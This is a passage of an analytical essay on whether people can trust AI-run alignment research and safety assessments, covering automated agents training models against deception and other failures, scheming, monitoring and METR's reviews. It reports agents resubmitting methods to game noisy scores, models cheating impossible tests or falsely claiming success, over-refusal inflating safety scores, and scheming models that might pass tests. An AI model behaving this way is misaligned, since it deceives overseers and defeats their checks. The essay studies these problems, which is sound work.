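In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to ten ways in which AI models misbehave. These include giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and making claims that a source does not support. They use "deception" to mean that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. For example, a small model may answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but say it is Sydney when a user asks it to continue a document that makes that claim.

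For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring program, also based on Claude, found no forbidden shortcut in the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or scenarios). The agents knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the test items.

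On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 40%, whereas the ordinary average is 57%. If a method made no improvement on just one benchmark, it would score zero. This made it hard for an agent to score well by fixing only part of the problem.

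Anthropic announced that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy (giving in to the user) and the highest was for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For deception the figure was 85%, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The human figures come from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a training method, which the team then implemented. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the human participants never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

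The figures for deception also compare different things. The 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, which Anthropic puts 20% ahead of the best human proposal. This is consistent with a chart in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which labels human ideas at 51% and 68%. The best human proposal was therefore about 14 points behind the agents' best method, rather than the 65 points between the two averages. Both used much the same idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

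### The best of a hundred useless methods

Agents that submit 160 ideas can report the one that scored highest, so luck is more likely to have inflated their result than that of a person who submits one idea. Suppose that 100 methods have no effect, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The error will exceed four points in the method's favour for about one method in 44, so there will usually be about two such methods among the 100. The largest of the 100 errors is 5.0 points on average. Someone who looks only at the top of the leaderboard will therefore see a method that appears to gain about five points, even though nobody has cheated.

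The researcher can then score the winner on questions that were not used to choose it. If the winner has no real advantage and the errors on the two tests are independent, it will on average gain nothing on the second test, and it will appear to gain five points or more only about once in 160 times. A method that really was five points better would again gain about five points. The researcher can therefore use the second test to tell the two cases apart without understanding how either method works.

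This only works if the researchers do not use the new test to make further choices. If they tested the ten leading methods on it and reported the best result, they would see an apparent gain of about three points even if all ten were useless. The new test also has to be different enough from the old one. The maths shortcut in the April study would have kept working on any number of new questions if the most common answer was usually right.

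Some of the August agents deliberately exploited random error. The team's monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how many earlier attempts failed, but a reader can't interpret a benchmark score without knowing how many other attempts were scored.

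Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selection makes their agents' scores too high. Their benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, or 7% of the gap if the untrained model starts at 50%. By this rough estimate, the luckiest of 150 useless methods would seem to close about 19% of the gap on a single benchmark, and it would have to be lucky on several at once to get a good combined score. Selection has probably inflated the 82% for deception, but it can't have produced most of it.

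### Tests the agents never saw

For each failure, the team withheld one benchmark and never told the agents its name. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had made no difference on these benchmarks, each would have had an even chance of beating the untrained model, and the probability of all ten doing so would have been about 1 in 1,000.

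The team then used the withheld benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of them. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, a program in which one AI model holds invented conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge scores the second model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen method did better than no training for almost every type of failure and length of conversation.

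The methods also worked when the team used them to train models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the ones the agents had worked on. Anthropic's announcement gives only the highest ratio, which was for power seeking. The ratio for deception was 4.5. Even the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

These results seem to depend on the agents having several benchmarks to improve at once. When the team scored agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 69% of the gap on a second benchmark and 2% on a third, and on a fourth it widened the gap by 12%. When the team repeated this with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, almost none of the improvement carried over.

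The team rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, including how well it followed instructions. All ten chosen methods passed this check, but it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is much harder to explain that way, even though the results are not fully independent, since some failures share a model. A reader who accepts that the methods work because they succeeded ten times out of ten should also accept that they probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

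In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts and is less well supported than a result on a withheld test would be.

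### Whether the model is now honest

A reader at another company might see the result for deception without knowing how the method works. She might conclude that the deception score rose, that the method works on other tests, or that the trained model is now honest.

She can know that the score rose. A separate program computed it, and the code and benchmarks are public, so others can repeat the measurement. She relies on the paper being truthful, as Edith relied on the physicists, but she doesn't need to understand the method. Because of selection, though, she should believe only that the score rose a great deal, not that the method closes exactly 82% of the gap.

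She can also know that the method works on the other tests the team ran, and on tests much like them. Again, she does not need to understand the method, because the withheld benchmark and the conversations would probably have exposed a useless one however it worked. Understanding starts to matter when she wants to predict the result of a test that nobody has run. In the April study, someone could have predicted that the second method would fail on code if they knew that it relied on the strong model's own guesses and that these were poor for code. If they knew only its scores on chat and maths, they would have expected it to succeed.

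The evidence does not support the belief that the model is honest, and some of it suggests the model is dishonest. In Petri's three-turn conversations, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for dishonesty and the trained one 5.7. So although the method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, the trained model still deceived people fairly often when another model pressed it to.

Chen and colleagues also audited three methods from lower down the deception leaderboard. One that had barely improved on the benchmarks scored 8.1, worse than no training. One from the middle scored 5.4, about the same as the winner, so moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought no detectable gain in honesty. They audited too few methods to say why, but they suggest that the benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, or that such small models could not become much safer in half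 an hour of training.

Even a perfect audit would not have established whether the model was honest. Nobody has a model of known honesty to check an audit against, the way people can check a thermometer in melting ice, so they can only compare the audit with other indirect measures. Petri's judge was a version of Claude, and might overlook the same kinds of deception as the agents that designed the training. The team also chose the withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others, in which a model gives way under pressure. They regard lying on instruction as a different mechanism, so a method could do well on every benchmark without making a model less likely to lie when told to.

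Understanding the method would help her somewhat. The agent built its training examples partly from lists of capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and similar facts. Some examples came in pairs that differed only in that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, and the model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. If she knew this, she might suspect that the model had become better at rejecting false claims about geography than at admitting its own mistakes, and she could test that. But the trained network is as opaque as any other, so she could understand the method completely and still not know whether the model is honest.

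### Why measurable tasks are the safest place to start

Chen and colleagues argue that research of this kind is comparatively safe to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, had warned that agents' errors could go unnoticed on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The August study avoids much of this danger because the team fixed its benchmarks in advance. The study's first version made the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Chen and colleagues later dropped that wording and removed "Reliably" from the title.

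They were right to do so, because people had chosen the benchmarks, and AI models graded many of the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone still has to judge how much any such measure reveals about alignment. Even so, a reader who defers to agents on a measurable task hardly has to trust them, because the evaluator scores the trained model, not the agent's claims about it. It would make little difference if an agent's explanation of its method were entirely wrong. Mistakes also tend to be found quickly and with little effort, as when the April method failed on Sonnet 4.

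A long search for high scores can also turn up flaws in the scoring. A model that refuses every request will never help anyone do harm, so agents can make a model look safer by making it refuse more. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, but the team rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. The best permitted attempt got 22. The team had foreseen this problem and built a check for it. Without the check, the less helpful model would have won and looked more than twice as safe. But in the April study, nobody had foreseen how the agents would cheat, so a reader's confidence in a score should depend partly on how hard people have looked for ways to get it undeservedly.

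The paper lists other limits. It did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. It checked for damage only to mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have harmed other abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 who took part. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists, so agents working on them would have no score to raise or show a reader.

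## A safety assessment built from AI-run research

The agents in the August study worked to raise benchmark scores, which a reader could look up. A company about to deploy a new AI system also has to decide whether it is safe, and no benchmark measures that. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the term "overall safety assessment" for a calibrated estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a system is to be safe in a stated respect. It could be a formal safety case, a company's risk report or one expert's judgement. They are mainly interested in whether a system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

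Suppose AI agents have done most of the research behind a safety assessment, and it concludes that the next system is very unlikely to be scheming. Someone who believes that conclusion because of the assessment is deferring to AI systems about whether an AI system deserves trust.

### Each generation helps to assess the next

People want agents to do this research because they may not have time to do it themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and they could easily fall behind if AI systems are speeding up the development of more capable AI.

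In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, people start with an Agent 0 that they have confirmed is not scheming. Agent 0 and its human colleagues work out how to align Agent 1, then assess whether they have succeeded. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the team working on Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each new agent is only a little more capable than the previous one, so that the previous one can do the research the new one requires.

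At first the agents run experiments, while people choose what to measure and decide what the results mean. Later the agents invent new measurements and new lines of research, and write more and more of the assessments. By then the people are much like a funding body judging the research it funded.

Each assessment in the chain has to be very reliable. If each had an independent 5% chance of clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%. The mistakes would not be independent, though, because an agent wrongly cleared at one step helps write the next assessment. So each assessment also has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

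### Misleading without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if every agent is honestly doing its best, the team could end up with an assessment that is compelling but wrong. They set aside the cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research, or where the team fails to find a way to align the next agent and knows that it has failed.

The argument depends on what kind of work goes into an assessment. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether someone has done them correctly. Others are fuzzy, but many of these are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can specify exactly what makes something one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, as it often is when people decide what a body of evidence implies. Most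 nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the ether, although they had no good evidence for it, and physicists changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

An overall safety assessment involves at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. The first is judging how much a measurement reveals about alignment. Researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network and experiments on weaker models, whose results may carry over only partly. The reader of the August study faced this problem when she asked whether a model with a better deception score was honest. The second task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

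People also get these things wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-run research will be harder to find. The first is that an agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten obvious errors and one in ten subtle ones. In a batch of papers with 100 of each, they find 100 errors and miss 100. Now suppose training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, so the next batch has 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. This time the reviewers find 18 and miss 82. Judging by the errors they found, they would think the work had become more than five times better, but the number they missed has fallen by less than a fifth.

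Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. Agents with the same weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Finally, agents produce research so fast that reviewers have to hurry, and hidden connections are harder to trace among thousands of papers than among ten.

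Lastly, the argument that a very capable system is safe may use ideas that people cannot follow. Number theorists could not follow most of the Riemann hypothesis proof either, but they could rely on Lean to check it. No existing program can check an argument about what an AI system is trying to do.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much harder AI errors are to find than human errors, and the difference may be smaller than they expect. Human scientists also write to please reviewers and pick up their colleagues' assumptions. The paper's figures are for errors that somebody caught. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures suggest that agents may pass off bad work as good when a task is too hard for them, which is worrying in research that is hard to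 check.

But much of the argument would still hold if agents made no more hidden errors than people do. In most sciences, errors that reviewers miss tend to be found later. If the ecologist's assistant was wrong about hedgerows, her experiment may well show it. Physicists correct their errors more efficiently than psychologists because they can test most of their hypotheses, which psychologists often can't do. In alignment research, the decisive test is to deploy the system, so a company whose assessment was too optimistic would learn of its mistake after a misaligned system was already in use. That may be tolerable with a weak system, but if the system could overpower its developers, they might not get a second attempt.

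### Ten studies that agree

The second hard-to-supervise task, combining the evidence, can go wrong even when no single study contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory, that an AI assistant behaves as it does because it is acting out a character that its training has selected. They give no figures, but an example with invented ones shows how much the shared assumption can matter.

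Suppose that before the research the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study has a 0.9 probability of a "no scheming" result if the agent is not scheming, and 0.3 if it is. Since 0.9 is three times 0.3, each "no scheming" result triples the odds that the agent is not scheming. If the studies are independent, ten such results multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.002%.

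Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten studies come out "no scheming" regardless. The probability of ten favourable results is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414 if the agent is not scheming, and
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100 if it is.

The chance that it is scheming is therefore 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.414), or about 19%. A reader who treated the studies as independent would have underestimated this chance by a factor of more than 10,000, even though she was right about how reliable each study was when the theory held.

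Almost all of the 0.100 comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. More studies that assume the theory can do nothing about that, whereas a single study of the same quality that doesn't depend on it helps a great deal:

| Evidence | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten favourable studies, all independent | 0.002% |
| Ten, with a 1% chance that a shared assumption fails | 2.7% |
| Ten, with a 10% chance that it fails | 19% |
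| The same ten and an eleventh that shares the assumption | 21% |
| The same ten and an eleventh that does not | 7% |

An eleventh favourable study that shares the assumption makes matters slightly worse, because studies that work properly should sometimes disagree. Even if the agent is not scheming, each has a one in ten chance of being unfavourable. With these figures, if nine studies had been favourable and one unfavourable, the reader could have ruled out a failure of the shared theory, and the chance of scheming would have been only 0.04%, far lower than with ten favourable studies.

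Real assumptions seldom fail so completely, and nobody can look up a figure like the 10%. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a network. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies can map such dependencies in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, but only the ones they know about. The dependencies may also change. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. A team could avoid some of the difficulty by asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but would then be relying on the agent's judgement about which papers were decisive.

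### The gauge that vouches for itself

Using AI systems to show that AI systems are safe also seems circular. Philosophers have studied a very simple form of this circularity, called bootstrapping. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without ever having checked whether it is reliable, though it is. One morning she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right. She does the same every day for a month. After thirty successes in thirty trials, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

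She has plainly learned nothing about the gauge. But a reliabilist seems committed to approving every step, since her eyes are reliable, the gauge is reliable, and generalising from thirty cases is a respectable way to reason. Vogel took this as an objection to reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is wider, because it affects any theory on which someone can gain knowledge from a source before she knows that it is reliable. The obvious remedy, requiring her to establish the source's reliability first, leads to the same regress that a strict reductionist about testimony faces, because she would need another source, whose reliability she would also have to establish.

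Philosophers still disagree about which step to reject, but Roxanne's month of readings is worthless as a test because a broken gauge would also have scored thirty out of thirty. A test supports a source only if the source could have failed it. If she had checked the tank with a dipstick each morning, the gauge could have failed the test, and thirty matches would have been evidence that it was reliable.

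Asking an assistant whether it is honest is close to Roxanne's method, because an honest assistant and a dishonest one would both say yes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, including Claude. For the same reason, Claude's approval of the assessment could add little to the case that Claude is safe. Its objections could still be valuable. If it points out that two figures contradict each other, a person can check them in the report without having to trust Claude.

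When one agent tests another, the second can fail, so this isn't simply bootstrapping. It is more like comparing two gauges from the same factory, which would reveal a loose wire in one of them but not a design fault that makes both stick at "full". An agent repeats Roxanne's mistake to the extent that a fault of its own would hide the same fault in the agent it tests. Whether AI systems can vouch for each other therefore has no useful general answer. For each fault that matters, people have to ask whether the checker would have caught it, and how they know.

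*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a practical example from Anthropic's report. For eleven months, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have revealed any misuse. Nobody could read 133 million exchanges, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models.

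People can read those 62 transcripts and form their own view. But anyone who believes there were no other dangerous exchanges is relying on Sonnet 5 not to have missed any. Reading a random sample of what it passed would hardly help. If it had missed one exchange in a million, it would have missed 133, and a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. A better check would be to mix in 200 transcripts that people already know to be dangerous and count how many Sonnet 5 flags. If it flagged all 200, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate for transcripts of that kind is no higher than about 1.5%.

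Like the dipstick, the planted transcripts provide an independent check, because people know the right answers without asking the system they are testing. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar checks for research agents. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. Or researchers could give agents the records of a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and see whether the agents reach the conclusions that turned out to be right. Such checks are seriously limited because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the argument about hidden errors is mainly about kinds they haven't.

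### Ordinary science and what it leaves over

Carlsmith is more hopeful about evaluating this research, and his reasons depend on dividing it differently, into three kinds. In the first, which includes the two Anthropic studies, the main question is whether a number went up. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions and whether the mathematics is right. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, researchers have no experiments or proofs to settle a question and must mostly just think about it.

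He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker, so that part of alignment will be harder to hand to agents safely. But he argues that people could automate the empirical part first and use it to improve how they evaluate the rest. For instance, agents could run a vast number of experiments on whether a debate between two AI systems helps a judge who knows less than either of them, or on how agents trained on work that people can check behave on work that people can't check.

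The second kind of experiment is directly relevant to whether to defer. People can evaluate research by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith doubts that the first method can be extended indefinitely, since it seems hard to help people hired online for small jobs judge new work in string theory, however good their AI tools are. With the second method, people might train an agent on easy problems and test it on hard ones whose answers they know but have withheld. If it did well, they would have some reason to rely on it for problems whose answers nobody knows.

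Bowkis and colleagues consider both methods and find a problem with each. If people cannot tell whether an agent has done the final task correctly, they cannot measure how well its good performance on other tasks carries over to the final one. Biologists have the same difficulty with AlphaFold, whose record covers only proteins that someone managed to measure. Debate works best on arguments in which one false step makes the conclusion fail, because the judge then has to examine only the disputed step. A safety assessment does not have that structure. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could examine every study and find nothing wrong, and the conclusion would still be badly overconfident because of how the studies were combined.

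Both sides expect experiments to help but still expect to need judgement. They disagree about how much the conclusion depends on that judgement. Carlsmith's strategy would work if better experiments kept shrinking the conceptual part until people could manage it. He describes the prospect as "a real shot" and regards failure as unfortunately plausible. The case for pessimism is that experiments can do least to support the last step of any assessment, which is to infer from a system's behaviour in tests how it will behave when it has real power.

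An earlier post, *Automation collapse* (2024), by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, raised a different problem. It argued that if people validate AI-generated alignment research by empirical testing, they will have to do much the same work to assure themselves that the result is safe as they would for research by humans. Suppose agents write ten thousand papers on how to train an honest model, and a company uses the best idea and then tests the model. The case for the model's honesty rests on the tests, so nobody has to believe the papers. They belong to the context of discovery, like the neural network that pointed mathematicians towards a conjecture about knots. This avoids deferring to the agents, but it also saves less time than the plan promised. To save more, people have to let agents design the tests and interpret the results, which means deferring to them again.

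In a 2025 post on how to "pass the buck" to AI, Joshua Clymer discussed when to hand alignment research over to it. He thinks human researchers don't have to work out how to align superintelligence themselves if they can build agents fit to replace them. In his view, handing over the work improves safety if the agents are capable enough to do it and people have good grounds to trust them with it. Carlsmith distinguishes more sharply between agents being able to do the research and people handing it over. Agents might do alignment research as well as the best human experts while people still supervise them, and he uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the research's safety or quality.

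Whether to hand over the work is a comparative question, separate from whether anyone knows that the next system is safe. If people have two years and would probably fail by themselves, it could be reasonable to give the work to agents that are somewhat less likely to fail. The decision would be justified, but that wouldn't mean people knew the agents' assessment was true.

### What METR could and could not confirm

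The August report is the early kind of assessment, in which AI systems supply part of the evidence. According to Constantin, it covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, whereas Anthropic rated it very low in February.

One of the report's main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the new ones each suggest that such a misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four grounds is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on combining them, which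 helps only to the extent that they could fail separately. A misaligned model that could tell when it was being tested might pass its assessment, and earlier models might have passed theirs in the same way. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

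Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

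This kind of agreement supports less than it seems to. A reader may reasonably believe that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because they were not capable of much harm, whatever their motives. Capabilities are easier to test than motives, and outsiders can test them too, although a model might conceal what it can do. But she has not learned much about whether the models were aligned, and this reassurance will stop applying as models become more capable.

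Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have produced the answer "low" even when the risk was higher, that answer is no better supported than Roxanne's belief in her gauge. The reviewers avoided her mistake because they had a separate reason for their conclusion.

METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that had a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing response as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence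 of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Someone who believed the February report because of the survey held a true belief for a poor reason, like the woman who looked at the stopped clock at noon.

METR's (2026) review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 drew on similar outside evidence. Its main concern was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also considered several of the supporting claims weak, but it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Bowkis and colleagues say alignment research lacks this kind of feedback. It was available here because the model was too weak for a mistake to be disastrous, but weeks of public use would be dangerous with a much more capable model.

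By November the argument from limited capabilities looked less secure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

Outsiders cannot easily judge this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

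A reader of those conclusions is in some ways like Edith, who accepted a published rate without seeing the photographs behind it. But Edith's physicists had settled methods for counting particles. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She accepts that other scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust them on difficult questions of judgement. She concludes that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and learn which evaluators are good. Much of the evidence redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both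 METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. So the reader has to trust METR on the questions where she most needs to see the evidence.

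## Publishing or approving a result one has not checked

A researcher who accepts an AI system's conclusion may be mistaken, but at first the mistake affects only her. If she publishes the conclusion or approves it for use, she asks other people to rely on it too, and they often will because her name is on it.

### The fertility paper

On 17 October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong", whose lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. According to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025), at least 20 of the paper's 61 references appear not to exist. The student had used AI to help with the references and had not checked the result. The corresponding author, Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean, was responsible for overseeing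 the work. He said he learned of the problem only after seeing the allegations online. One of the invented papers listed him as its author, so he might have noticed the problem sooner if he had read the references.

Yip apologised but denied that this breached academic integrity, on the grounds that the paper's content was not fabricated and had passed two rounds of review. The journal at first largely agreed and planned to publish a correction. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reports that by 14 November the journal was investigating under the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December. Two days later the university confirmed that AI had generated some of the references and that the student had not disclosed this. RTHK's *HKU confirms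 fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left his research committees, and that the student faced disciplinary procedures.

The clearest breach was of Springer Nature's rule that authors must disclose any use of a language model beyond basic copy editing. The paper contained no disclosure. The editorial office hadn't checked the references either. Ngo (2025), in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*, reports that the retraction note acknowledged this oversight.

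### The same fault, different penalties

Other editors and organisers have treated the same fault differently. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI research. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In a response in Fortune (2026), NeurIPS pointed out that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

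The Association for Computational Linguistics was much stricter. In final checks before its 2026 conference, its chairs found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work, and rejected them all. They did so whether a person or a language model had made up the reference. The association later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

The kind of slip that NeurIPS described does happen. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary in July 2026 because its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn the database numbers of the papers they were citing into formatted references. They had not checked the output, and most of the papers in the published list could not be found. PNAS holds authors fully responsible for anything they generate with AI and requires them to verify it. (They had also broken its rules by using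 AI to make a figure.)

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. This mistake may therefore become uncommon, but authors will still have to decide what they can sign without checking.

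### What one must know to assert something

In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that assertion has one basic rule, which is to assert only what you know. As evidence, he noted that people challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?" and that it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." He also cited lottery tickets like Zakharova's. Before hearing the result, the holder may say that her ticket has almost certainly lost, but she may not flatly say that it has lost. So a high probability does not seem to be enough for assertion.

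Breaking the rule is not always blameworthy. The woman who looked at the stopped clock and told a friend it was noon asserted something she did not know, but nobody would blame her.

The ACL chairs write that a citation is "a formal assertion of a relationship between works". If so, the Hong Kong authors made at least 20 assertions they did not know to be true, because the assertions were false. Yip, however, was defending the paper's conclusions about fertility, which the authors may well have known from their own analysis of the data. A false reference doesn't make the sentence that cites it false, but readers can't use it to check that sentence.

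Suppose the student had used a much better tool, one that got 99% of references right. She would have had good reason to believe each reference in her list, but she was signing all 61. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.99⁶¹, or about 54%. For that chance to reach 95%, the tool could make at most about one error in 1,200 references. She could have looked up all 61 in about two hours, at two minutes each.

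Lackey rejects Williamson's rule. In her example, a creationist schoolteacher tells her pupils that human beings evolved. The teacher doesn't believe this and therefore doesn't know it, but she seems to do nothing wrong. Lackey proposes that it need only be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts. The Hong Kong authors probably failed this standard too, since by late 2025 it was hardly reasonable to believe an unchecked list of references from an AI tool.

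### The doctor who passes on a diagnosis

Lackey also thinks that someone can know something without being in a position to assert it. In her 2011 example, an oncologist, Matilda, is off work when a patient's scans arrive, so a competent colleague, Nancy, reads them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient, Derek, that he has pancreatic cancer.

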